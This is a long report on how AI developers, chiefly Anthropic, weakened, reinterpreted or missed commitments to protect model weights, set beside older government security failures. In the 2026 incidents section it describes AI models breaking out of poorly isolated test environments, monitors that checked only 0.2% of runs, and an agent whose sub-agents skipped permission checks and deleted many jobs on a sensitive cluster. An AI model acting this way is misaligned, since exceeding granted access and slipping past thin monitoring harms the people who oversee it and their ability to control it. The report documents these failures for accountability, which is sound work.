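If a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready, the developer can pause, as OpenAI did in August 2026, or change the promise. Anthropic's changes are the easiest to follow because it has published nine versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* since September 2023, with a changelog that explains most of the revisions.

A company can depart from a promise in at least five ways:

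- narrower scope: it promises to stop fewer attackers or prevent fewer dangers
- later trigger: the protection becomes due only when models are more capable
- softer wording: a commitment becomes a goal or a recommendation
- missed deadline: the wording stays the same, but the company doesn't deliver on time
- correction of a badly designed rule: it drops a requirement that did little for safety or got in its way

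Anyone can spot softer wording by comparing two texts, but deciding whether a rule was badly designed takes more judgement, and a company that finds a promise hard to keep has a motive to call it a bad rule. The same change can also both correct a bad rule and weaken the promise.

| Version | Date | Main wording on security |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Harden security against non-state attackers and provide "some defense" against states |
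| 2.0 | October 2024 | Be "highly protected" against most attackers; mitigate "most insider risk" |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Same standard, but no promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Mitigate only "basic insider risk" |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Keep at least the ASL-3 protections; roughly SL4 becomes a recommendation to the industry |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Same as 3.0, with a revised threshold for automated AI research |

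### The 2023 policy and its first rewrite

Anthropic introduced the first version as a public commitment to a concrete framework, which it expected to evolve. For ASL-3, it listed specific measures, such as storing the weights centrally, giving staff access only through managed interfaces, and setting decoys. It also planned to wait for RAND's report on model weights and then publish a fuller list of the measures it had implemented.

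In October 2024, five months after RAND published its report, Anthropic released a non-binding list of the controls it planned for ASL-3. The list was weaker than what Anthropic had announced, because the company could drop a planned control without breaking a promise.

In version 2.0, published the same day, Anthropic replaced the required measures with a requirement to be highly protected against a list of attackers. The list included criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, Anthropic's own employees, and state programmes that attack widely without choosing specific targets. It excluded states that specifically target Anthropic.

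This change made it harder for outsiders to check whether Anthropic had kept its promise, since they could no longer compare its systems with a list of measures. But the promise was now more definite about which attackers the protection should stop, and the company could replace outdated measures. The change therefore seems to be mainly a correction. Excluding targeted state attacks may have narrowed the scope, although "some defense" was so vague that it's hard to tell.

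Other changes in version 2.0 fit the less flattering categories better. According to Anthropic's changelog, a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own no longer automatically triggered stricter safeguards. It would only lead to more testing and faster preparation, which moves the trigger later. Anthropic had decided that this ability, at the level it first had in mind, didn't call for ASL-3. It also removed protection against distillation from the standard for its weaker models because it judged that they weren't yet dangerous enough.

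Anthropic also admitted that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month limit. It said the delay had allowed better testing, and it extended the interval to six months. Three days did little harm, and rushed tests can miss dangerous abilities, so the old rule may well have been too strict. But with the longer interval, a model could improve for twice as long before anyone had to test it again.

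### Did Anthropic define ASL-4 in time?

In 2023, Anthropic promised that by the time it reached ASL-3, it would define ASL-4, the next level of protection. This was meant to prevent a company from building a dangerous model before deciding how well to protect it.

Anthropic activated ASL-3 for its model Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. It had set capability thresholds at which a model would need more than ASL-3, but it hadn't published a full ASL-4 standard or the "warning sign evaluations", tests meant to show when a model was getting close to the next level.

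When a journalist asked about this, Anthropic called the 2023 text outdated. It said the October 2024 rewrite had changed the levels to refer to groups of safeguards rather than models. It later added that its current policy defined the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Those thresholds fulfilled part of the original promise, but not the part about tests.

Anthropic had also formally withdrawn the promise on 31 March 2025, about seven weeks before it activated ASL-3. It argued in the changelog that dangerous abilities don't naturally come in matching levels, so defining each level in advance would make the policy needlessly complicated. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

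The argument is reasonable, because a model might be close to a threshold for biology but far from one for automated research. However, it explains why Anthropic dropped the levels better than why it dropped the advance warning, since the company could have promised to define tests for each ability separately.

Anthropic therefore didn't break the promise in the narrow sense, because it withdrew the promise before it fell due. It also said it was using ASL-3 as a precaution, without having determined that the model needed it. But someone who had relied on the 2023 text would not have received what Anthropic had promised, so the case is closest to a missed deadline. They could also easily have overlooked the change, because Anthropic disclosed the withdrawal only in the policy document's changelog and described version 2.1 on its public page as "minor updates".

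### Was the insider change minor?

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic widened its exclusion of insiders by changing a footnote. It had promised to mitigate "most insider risk", but after the change it promised to mitigate only "basic insider risk".

The new definitions classified insiders by their access, not their skill. An insider was "basic" if they had no access to systems that process model weights. Anyone who had such access, or could request it temporarily, was "sophisticated", and protection against them was out of scope. A newly hired researcher who knew nothing about hacking would therefore be sophisticated if she could request access, while an expert hacker in the legal department might be basic.

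Anthropic called the change minor because it thought theft by employees added little to the dangers ASL-3 was meant to prevent. The argument is fairly good if the worry is that thousands of amateurs will get help with weapons.

It is weaker for models that can do AI research. The ASL-3 standard also applied to a model that could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and no stronger standard was required until a model reached the next threshold, dramatically accelerating AI progress. A rival could gain a great deal by stealing a model in that range, and the theft would be dangerous even if the policy was mainly about sabotage by the AI itself.

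The timing also led critics to suspect that Anthropic couldn't meet the old standard and lowered it just before it would apply. There are more innocent explanations, such as that Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep. Outsiders can't tell which is true because Anthropic didn't publish what prompted the change or how many employees it affected.

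Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the policy at Anthropic, later gave some support to both sides. He wrote that colleagues had disagreed about what ASL-3 security was supposed to achieve. Some thought it should prevent even skilled technical employees with authorised access to the weights from stealing them, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower goal that didn't include stopping such employees, and he thought the company probably met it.

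If he's right, the old rule may have been badly designed, because it required something Anthropic couldn't deliver in time. But the change, though short, clearly narrowed the rule's scope by excluding the people best placed to steal the weights.

### Do a cloud company's staff count as insiders?

Anthropic runs its models in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, some of which compete with it. In late 2025, Habryka, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that this arrangement broke the policy. His argument went like this:

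1. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams.
2. The weights were on machines in many ordinary data centres belonging to the cloud companies.
3. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, its espionage team would have virtually unlimited physical access to the machines.
4. A competent team with such access could extract the weights without much difficulty.

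The weights would then be only as safe as the cloud company allowed. Habryka objected that Anthropic had promised something it wasn't doing. He didn't consider its choice especially reckless, and he estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would think such a theft worth attempting within the next year.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment, with no exceptions. Another reply from Anthropic, apparently by Karnofsky, added that the attack Habryka described was out of scope because of the May 2025 change. Both statements can be true if Anthropic protected its cloud machines to the ASL-3 standard but did not require that standard to cover theft ordered by the cloud company's own executives.

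The second reply depends on the meaning of "insider". Karnofsky cited a definition from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, which he thought supported a broad reading that can include people at a partner company. Habryka had asked five to 15 people how they read the policy, and none of those outside Anthropic read it that way. He estimated that the broad reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, while the people he asked had expected 50 to 100.

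The difference matters because each additional person is another possible thief. If each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year, the illustrative rate used earlier for staff access, the chance of at least one theft that year rises from about 10% for 100 people to 92% for 2,500. Most cloud staff would probably find a theft much harder than this assumes, but the example shows how much risk a definition can exclude from a promise.

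Karnofsky then said he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and that Anthropic's partners didn't have thousands of such people. He didn't know why the policy referred to access to "systems that process model weights". This made the excluded group smaller, but it also weakened his original answer, because a cloud technician who can reach the machine but has no authorised access to the weights would no longer be excluded. Anthropic would have to protect against them. Karnofsky guessed it would be quite difficult for such a person to get the weights out, though he wasn't confident.

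Nobody outside the companies can say whether Anthropic broke its promise, because that depends on secret details of its protections. Habryka has the better case on the wording. Anthropic had listed corporate espionage teams among the attackers it would stop, and few readers would guess that this excluded the corporations that had its weights in their buildings. Anthropic's interpretation narrowed the promise while the text stayed the same.

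Karnofsky said he would push for the next version to be clearer or to better match the dangers he considered important. In the current version, Anthropic avoids the problem by omitting the list of attackers. For models that could help amateurs make weapons, it expects to prevent individuals and small teams from causing catastrophes with stolen weights. It recommends precautions against "opportunistic theft", which doesn't describe an espionage team acting on an executive's orders.

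### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic had earlier committed not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its RSP replaced that commitment with two separate sets of measures: Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the industry. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains which measures are in each set. Both work at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, but the assessment is their own.

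Anthropic still promised to keep at least its ASL-3 protections, whatever its competitors did. Security at about RAND's SL4, which Williams and Freund equate with the old policy's ASL-4 security standard, became a recommendation. Much of the requirement for a strong argument that a model won't make catastrophes significantly more likely also became a recommendation. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, except in cases that depend on competitors.

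Anthropic added a Frontier Safety Roadmap with security goals, which it describes as public goals and "not hard commitments". It also added Risk Reports, published every three to six months, in which it must explain how dangerous its models are and why it is continuing anyway.

The old promise always had an escape clause, and Williams and Freund trace how it broadened. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024, it could do so if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection.

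Before Version 3.0, Anthropic had to protect its models well unless it had grounds to invoke the escape clause. Now it has to go beyond its basic protections only if it has a clear lead or its competitors are well protected. The change matters most when nobody knows how secure the competitors are, which is probably the usual situation, because that lack of information no longer leaves Anthropic bound by its promise.

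Moving SL4 to the recommendations is the clearest example of softer wording in the policy's history, but version 3.0 also raised a capability threshold. Under the previous policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain how it had reduced the risks of a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend). On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its newest model hadn't reached this threshold, but that it was becoming harder to rule this out confidently. Two weeks later, the company replaced the threshold with the higher one.

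Anthropic also narrowed the policy's scope by removing radiological and nuclear weapons from the dangers it covered. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic gave no explanation, and suggest it may no longer have considered these dangers likely to cause a catastrophe.

### Karnofsky's reasons

Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and had been pushing for the change since about February 2025. He thinks the old policy was a flawed first attempt, and that Anthropic was wrong to let people believe it had committed to pausing unilaterally. He doesn't see the new version as a reluctant retreat.

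One of Karnofsky's reasons is that Anthropic could not reach the next level of security in time. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed attackers by then unless Anthropic paused, perhaps for years, or put so much into security that the effect would be much the same. He thought a pause would let less careful companies take the lead. Staff had to choose between projects that were unlikely to work and ordinary improvements that would not be enough.

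He also thought the policy distorted the company's judgement. Brittney Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that he described enormous pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, because admitting that a model had them could have forced a slowdown. He didn't believe Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. But the policy depended on honest measurement, so punishing the company for an unwelcome result was a real problem.

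Karnofsky's third complaint was about priorities. The effort to reach ASL-3 had concentrated on a few measures, especially output-rate limits. He thought these were probably a reasonable investment, but worried that the company had neglected dull improvements that would have helped against many kinds of attack. He now prefers ambitious but achievable goals, because people work hard to reach them, whereas they tend to meet only the literal wording of unachievable ones.

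These reasons justify some parts of the change better than others. Karnofsky cites RAND's judgement that SL5 was impossible at the time, but the standard that became a recommendation was about SL4. RAND thought SL4 would be costly and inconvenient, which isn't the same as impossible. An impossible deadline is also a good reason to start early and set intermediate goals, as the Roadmap does, but Anthropic could have added a Roadmap and kept the final goal. Karnofsky answers that two sets of goals would have confused staff about which to follow.

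The point about distorted judgement is stronger. A company that faces no penalty for crossing a threshold can be more honest about having crossed it, but it also has less reason to have the protection ready. It could instead reduce the pressure on its judgement by letting outsiders decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

Version 3.0 therefore partly corrected a badly designed rule, and Karnofsky's account shows that the rule's problems were not just an excuse for changing it. But the old rule was most burdensome in the situation it was written for, when a model becomes dangerous before its protection is ready. Gallagher quotes a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would easily discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", though Karnofsky would dispute "easily", since the revision took him a year.

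### GovAI researchers' assessment

Williams and Freund at first disliked version 3.0 but liked it more after studying it. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and actually pause, keep it and use the escape clause when necessary, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last option, because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and a promise the company won't keep misleads everyone who relies on it.

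They also valued the Risk Reports, which cover models that Anthropic uses only internally. A thief could steal such a model before the public knows it exists. They said no other frontier developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that works better and costs about the same, which could raise security if one company finds a cheap improvement.

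But Williams and Freund thought dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the old promise would have been an obvious scandal, but Anthropic may attract little attention if it admits a high risk in a report and then justifies the release. They worried that competitors would copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals.

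They concluded that the effect would depend on how Anthropic carried out the policy and how other companies reacted.

### Changes since February 2026

Anthropic has revised the policy four more times, and some of the changes made it stricter. In April, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. In July, it required itself to disclose when it removes something from the public version.

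Another change in July is harder to classify. Anthropic had promised to show the complete Risk Reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, but now promises to show them to at least 200 employees. Everyone else with that clearance gets a version with small omissions. This improves security because fewer people can leak sensitive details, but it also means fewer people can notice if the company is breaking its own policy.

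Anthropic also clarified when AI has sped up research enough to cross its highest threshold. If progress from other sources fell by half and AI made up the difference, the overall pace would stay the same. Anthropic wouldn't consider the threshold crossed on this basis, even though AI would be doing much of the work. The threshold would still be crossed if models could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost.

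This threshold is a later trigger for weight security. Anthropic explains that it is meant to detect runaway acceleration, and a constant pace doesn't qualify. That makes sense for predicting how fast AI will improve, but less sense for deciding how well to protect the weights, because a thief whose own research is slowing down would have even more use for a model that can compensate.

### Have other companies done the same?

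Among other developers, the clearest disputes are about how companies applied their policies rather than how they rewrote them. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the High threshold for hacking. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, argues that reaching this threshold should also have triggered safeguards against misalignment.

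OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods. It acknowledged that it had no robust way of testing for that ability. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found nothing ambiguous in the wording. If OpenAI's reading stands, the safeguards become mandatory later, and nobody can reliably tell when that point has been reached. A company could interpret a security threshold in the same way, although this dispute wasn't about protecting weights.

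OpenAI's unfinished safeguards for Critical models raise a similar problem to the dispute over Anthropic's ASL-4. Neither company had fully worked out the next level of protection by the time it reached the one before. However, OpenAI tightened its actual security in response to Astra, though its written policy did not keep up.

Google's case is about testing, which determines when stricter security is due. In February 2026, Google released an updated version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new evaluations after a material increase in performance. It told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on the older model, and later added that it had done further safety tests. A week after the Deep Think release, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation.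 Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on that model. If so, Google missed its deadline by about a week.

The clearest missed deadline was xAI's: the company published its full policy in August 2025, six months late. The policy ruled out releasing any model that lied more than half the time on a certain test. A week later, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on that test, and the company said the limit didn't apply to coding models. This interpretation narrowed the policy, much as Anthropic's interpretation of "insider" narrowed its own.

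These cases show that Anthropic isn't unusual in loosening promises that become awkward. They don't show that it has done so more than others, even though its list of changes is the longest. It promised more at the start and so had more to withdraw, while companies with vague policies rarely have to weaken them. It also publishes the changelog that critics use against it.

Google DeepMind has moved in the other direction. For any threshold that previously called for SL2, its Security Level 2+ adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. But the company only recommends this level, which is softer wording than Anthropic used in 2024.

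## How well protected are the weights today?

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below RAND's SL3, the level that should stop criminal gangs and insiders but not an intelligence service. The grade came from two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters couldn't verify it, and neither company immediately answered its questions, according to Daily Sabah. The Financial Times didn't claim that anyone had stolen weights. As newmoney's Greek account of the article points out, the grade is an estimate of how well the defences would hold up.

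The two people who placed the companies "at or just below SL3" may have been comparing them with RAND's 2024 list of measures, with its 262 controls from August 2026, or with the attackers that SL3 should stop. They may also have had different systems in mind. A company with a training cluster at SL3 and a research server at SL2 could reasonably be given either grade. The accounts by newmoney and Daily Sabah mention security assessments, but not who carried them out or whether anyone tried to break in.

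Brianna Rosen, research director at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told the newspaper that the companies were not fully at SL3. Her statement is better evidence than the anonymous grade because she gave her name and has studied the companies' security practices. But she may have relied on the same assessments, so the two don't necessarily confirm each other. She said the industry had been warned for years and hadn't acted fast enough. She also thinks companies can't solve the problem alone, because they need classified threat assessments and specialist help from the government.

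Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency (NSA), said the companies could do far more about security and "should frankly be required to", according to Gupta in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*.

Neither company disputed the grade in the replies newmoney reported. Anthropic said it had worked very hard to protect its most advanced models and had invested more in recent months. It called protection against states a national security matter that requires companies and governments to work together. OpenAI said protecting the weights was among its highest priorities and that it had several layers of defence, some of which use its own most advanced models. Both statements could be true of a company at SL2, SL3 or SL4.

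The story got more attention because the NSA had issued a warning two days earlier. According to Daily Sabah, the agency said unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though US officials added that the risk was not immediate or widespread. If a model can help break encryption, a state that steals it could use it to help decrypt messages it has already intercepted and stored.

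### What Anthropic had already admitted

Anthropic had conceded part of this in its August 2026 risk report. According to a blogger's summary, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic confirms in the appendix on weight security that its ASL-3 protections still do not cover attacks by sophisticated insiders, or by states that combine several new zero-days. It adds that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop such attackers.

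This supports the newspaper's grade of "just below" SL3, at least for Anthropic. SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, and Anthropic says it can't reliably stop sophisticated ones, a term it has used for employees with access to systems that process the weights. Because Anthropic says this itself, the point doesn't depend on an anonymous source. Its claim about competitors is weaker evidence, because it can't inspect their systems and looks better if they have the same problem.

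Anthropic lists ten controls that protect the weights. The descriptions in the right-hand column are general explanations of what such controls do.

| Control | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing bandwidth | Slow down the copying of a large file |
| Approval by two people for access to weights | Make one dishonest employee or stolen account insufficient |
| List of permitted programs | Keep an intruder's own software from running |
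| Hardware security keys | Make a stolen password useless by itself |
| Device authorisation | Admit only devices the company has approved |
| Restrictions on cloud storage locations | Keep files out of unapproved storage |
| Hourly re-authentication for powerful cloud accounts | Make a hijacked session expire quickly |
| Network segmentation | Keep an intruder in one part of the network from reaching the rest |
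| Central monitoring for anomalies | Alert staff to unusual activity |
| Checks on where a request comes from | Reject sensitive operations from unapproved locations |

RAND recommends many of the same measures for SL3. But four of the ten (the security keys, the device checks, the hourly re-authentication and the location checks) mainly stop outsiders who impersonate an employee. An engineer stealing the weights from her own desk, with her own key and laptop, passes all four. To stop her, Anthropic has to rely on the second person's approval, the bandwidth limits, the restrictions on programs and storage, and the monitoring. Anthropic said in 2024 that it was planning an insider-threat programme. The list doesn't include one, though the company may have one anyway.

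The list is also less informative than it looks, because Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls and redacted them from the public version without saying which six. This is sensible in one way, since attackers could exploit the exceptions. But a caveat could be anything from a brief exception for emergency repairs to a whole data centre where the control doesn't work yet.

### Protection that loses value while it stays the same

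According to rud.is, Anthropic expects weights to become harder to protect for three reasons. The company keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies, which gives attackers more places to try. AI improves attackers' abilities faster than companies improve their defences. And as developers make it harder to misuse or distil a model through ordinary accounts, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison, so Anthropic's success against distillation could lead to more attempts to steal its weights.

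A figure from Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* illustrates the second reason. The time between the discovery of a software flaw and the confirmation of a working attack fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to ten hours in 2026. RAND's 2024 benchmark for SL3 gives a company seven days to install critical updates on production systems. That was strict when attackers needed months, but a company that follows the rule today could leave a flaw unpatched for most of a week after an attack becomes possible. A company can therefore fall below SL3 without relaxing any of its security measures.

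Meanwhile, the weights are becoming more valuable. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic disclosed in August that it had an internal model, Model 2, somewhat more capable than the best model it offered to customers. Anthropic planned to use it only inside the company. In a test made from research problems Anthropic's staff had already solved, Model 2 found the cause of 62.8% of the problems, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%.

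Anthropic hasn't reached the threshold at which its policy calls for the most ambitious security research to be complete. But thezvi notes that weight security is "still stuck at ASL-3" while the models improve. A state that wanted to speed up its own AI research would presumably prefer Model 2 to any model on sale.

### What the incidents of 2026 revealed

The break-ins by AI models in 2026 tested some of the defences that also protect weights, although they were not attempts to steal weights. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the missing isolation in three of them to a mistake in a third party's test environment. In a fourth case, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so the isolation didn't fail.

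The mistake shows that Anthropic trusted someone else to isolate the test environment and didn't check the isolation well enough. It doesn't prove that a thief could have reached the weights, because a test environment is normally separate from the servers that hold them. A program that keeps trying to reach the internet, which RAND recommends for SL4, would probably have revealed the open connection on the first day.

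Instead, it took about three months. In a letter to Anthropic published by Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress note that the company began reviewing its records only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

Anthropic had monitors that read what its models were doing, but according to rud.is, they checked only 0.2% of the category in which all the cyber incidents happened. If ten of Anthropic's 141,006 test runs had gone wrong, a random 0.2% sample, or about 280 runs, would have had about a 2% chance of including at least one of the ten. A thief who used a thinly monitored channel would have similar odds of escaping this kind of check, although the separate monitoring of access to weights might still catch him.

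Another incident happened closer to Anthropic's core systems. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that could act without asking permission, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs running there. Anthropic wasn't logging this employee's use of AI, so it found out only because the jobs had disappeared, a sign that copying data would not have left. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no record that would confirm this.

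Suppliers were a weak point too. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks, the key gave them access to models including Mythos Preview, which wasn't generally available, but not to the weights. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of learning about the access, so it lasted that long mainly because Anthropic hadn't detected it sooner.

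A control can also be off without anyone realising. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for blocking help with biological weapons didn't run on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access. According to rud.is, the setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have caught. These filters don't protect the weights, but the case shows that a control on a company's list may not be working everywhere it should.

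Anthropic also let a METR staff member attack its monitoring system for three weeks in February and March. The tester found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. The company said none was as severe as those it already knew about, but as thezvi remarks, that isn't very comforting, because it means the company knew of worse ones.

After the incidents, OpenAI tightened network access and permissions, and Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Anthropic also has new controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping permission checks, but its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters. These changes improve isolation and monitoring, which weight security also needs, but they don't provide the rebuilt hardware and physically limited connections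 that SL4 requires.

Most of these reported failures are Anthropic's because it published an unusually detailed account of them. They are poor evidence that Anthropic is less secure than OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI, since a company that monitors and publishes less would have fewer known failures.

### Scores for what companies publish

Outside researchers comparing more companies have had to rely mostly on public documents. In 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for unreleased weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed rubric to score 16 companies on these commitments, based on what they had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest overall, with 83%. For weight security, the average was 17%, and 11 of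 the 16 companies scored zero.

A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence that the company had kept its promise. The company may still have good security. Because the scores are based on disclosures, a company that describes mediocre defences in detail would score higher than one that has excellent defences but doesn't describe them. Companies have a legitimate reason to keep some details secret, but that doesn't explain a zero very well, because a company can say that it has an insider-threat programme, or that an outside team tested its systems, without telling a thief how to get in.

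*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from December 2025, scores 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. They are an even less direct measure of weight security, because they cover how a company identifies, analyses and manages risks in general, and a company could raise its score by rewriting its policy without changing any of its systems.

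Inspections of real buildings are rarer. TIME's *Exclusive Report* described in April 2025 how Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, spent a year studying data centres. They and former special forces members who specialised in cyberespionage visited one run by a leading American technology company. They also interviewed officials and data centre operators. They concluded that all of the top AI data centres, probably including those under construction, were vulnerable to theft and sabotage. Edouard Harris warned that it might be impossible to make dozens of sites secure enough.

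The Harrises also heard that attackers had stolen intellectual property from a top company's AI data centre. They didn't name the company, and intellectual property could mean anything from chip designs to weights. One visit and a set of interviews can reveal common weaknesses but can't establish how secure every site is, and much has changed since early 2025. Still, the Harrises had been inside at least one site, and their conclusion fits what Anthropic later said about states.

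### What outsiders cannot check

Even less is publicly known about how well Google, Meta and xAI protect their weights. The newspaper's grade covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, and the other companies' policies mainly describe protections they intend to have. Google owns many of its data centres and designs its own AI chips, so it depends less on other companies than Anthropic does. That could make its weights more secure, but Google also failed to notice Ding's uploads for about a year.

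Even Anthropic's account is self-reported. According to thezvi, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but hadn't. The report covered events only up to 15 July, a month before publication. Outsiders can't tell which of the known weaknesses Anthropic has fixed since then, how serious the redacted exceptions are, or how long a skilled team would need to steal the weights.

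Members of Congress have had trouble finding out too. In a letter published by Casar's office, they told Anthropic that its "unwillingness" to provide the information they had requested was deeply concerning. They asked it to commit to a full public report on its three incidents, with a complete timeline and all of METR's findings. Ro Khanna's letters to five companies in September 2026 directly addressed the danger of Chinese theft. As the senior minority member of his committee, Khanna can ask the companies how well they protect their weights but can't compel them to answer.

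## What happened when earlier protective plans were not carried out?

Frontier developers have published security promises only since 2023, too recently to show how such plans usually turn out. Official investigators have examined four older cases, involving the US nuclear weapons laboratories, the federal personnel agency, Microsoft, and the US military's contractors. In each case, an organisation held something that foreign spies wanted, knew about the danger and had a plan, but didn't carry out the plan in time.

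### The nuclear weapons laboratories

The US Department of Energy owns the laboratories that design the country's nuclear weapons. In March 1999, during a scandal over suspected Chinese spying, President Clinton asked his Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board to investigate the laboratories' security. A panel led by former senator Warren Rudman interviewed more than 100 witnesses in three months and reported its findings in the board's *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst* (1999).

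The Department of Energy had long known about its security weaknesses. In 1986, its inspectors warned that a user at one laboratory could relabel a secret computer file as unclassified and move it to an open part of the system without anyone noticing. In April 1999, Energy Secretary Bill Richardson confirmed that secret nuclear weapons codes at Los Alamos had ended up on an unclassified system.

There were also plenty of plans. A task force proposed reforms in December 1990, but a new administration took office two years later and had other priorities. Deputy Secretary Charles Curtis drew up another list in late 1996, and the department dropped it after he left. Also in 1996, an internal group asked for a clearer definition of the topics that were too sensitive to discuss freely with foreign visitors, but set no deadline. It also asked for a senior review of foreign visits, to be finished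 by June 1997. The panel found no evidence that anyone had done either, so the deadline apparently made no difference.

Clinton then tried a presidential directive, known as PDD-61, which ordered 13 changes to the department's defences against spies. It moved slowly:

- 11 February 1998: Clinton signs the directive.
- 1 April: a senior FBI official takes over the department's counterintelligence office.
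- 1 July: he delivers his 90-day study, a day after the Energy Secretary has resigned.
- 13 November: the new secretary, Richardson, sends the White House an action plan.
- 4 March 1999: the laboratories receive the plan for carrying it out.

The president's directive therefore took almost 13 months to reach the people who had to follow it. It gave the secretary 120 days to report to the White House. He was at least three months late, even counting the 120 days from the FBI official's arrival.

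It was often unclear who had to act. Sandia laboratory answered to nine security offices within the department. When the panel asked senior officials whom they reported to, the usual answer was "It depends." The department also had nine secretaries in 22 years, so officials who disliked a reform could wait for the next secretary.

Security also hindered the laboratories' work, which depended on scientists from around the world. The number of foreign visitors to key weapons laboratories rose from 3,800 a year in the late 1980s to 5,900 in the mid-1990s. In 1994, the department let two laboratories skip some background checks on visitors to save money and reduce a backlog. Staff who ignored the rules risked little. According to a 1998 review, the department had no adequate penalty for a contractor running a laboratory, short of cancelling the whole contract.

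Lack of money or technology can't explain all the delays. At one site, officials took 35 months to write a work order to replace a lock. A broken doorknob on a door to sensitive areas went unrepaired for 45 months. Meanwhile, Los Alamos had more than four weapons for every armed guard. The panel remarked that foreign agents probably couldn't shoot their way in, but could probably apply for a pass and start a conversation.

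There is much better evidence about why the reforms stalled than about what damage the delay caused. Peter Lee, a former employee of the Livermore laboratory, pleaded guilty in 1997 to passing secrets to China in 1985. In 1995, US intelligence obtained a Chinese document that described seven American warheads, but the information had been widely available to the military and its contractors, so the leak may not have come from a laboratory. In most cases, the panel thought spying could plausibly be inferred but saw no irrefutable proof.

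By June 1999, the department had reportedly carried out most of what the directive required. But the panel noted that a disloyal employee could still copy nuclear secrets onto a tape and walk out with it. It doubted that the reforms would outlast Richardson and recommended a more independent agency for the weapons work. Congress created one, the National Nuclear Security Administration. A commission that reported in May 2002 still thought the department needed clear procedures for combining science with security, according to *Science and Security at Risk* in Issues in Science and Technology.

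### The Office of Personnel Management

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) keeps records on US government employees. In 2015, these included the results of background investigations, which can contain details about a person's debts, relationships and past mistakes. A foreign intelligence service could use these details to decide whom to bribe or blackmail.

The inspector general of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had warned about the agency's security for years. An inspector general is an independent watchdog within an agency who can investigate and recommend changes but can't order them. The plan was mostly to install basic protections that federal rules already required. OPM's leaders were responsible for carrying it out, above all its director, Katherine Archuleta, and its chief information officer, Donna Seymour.

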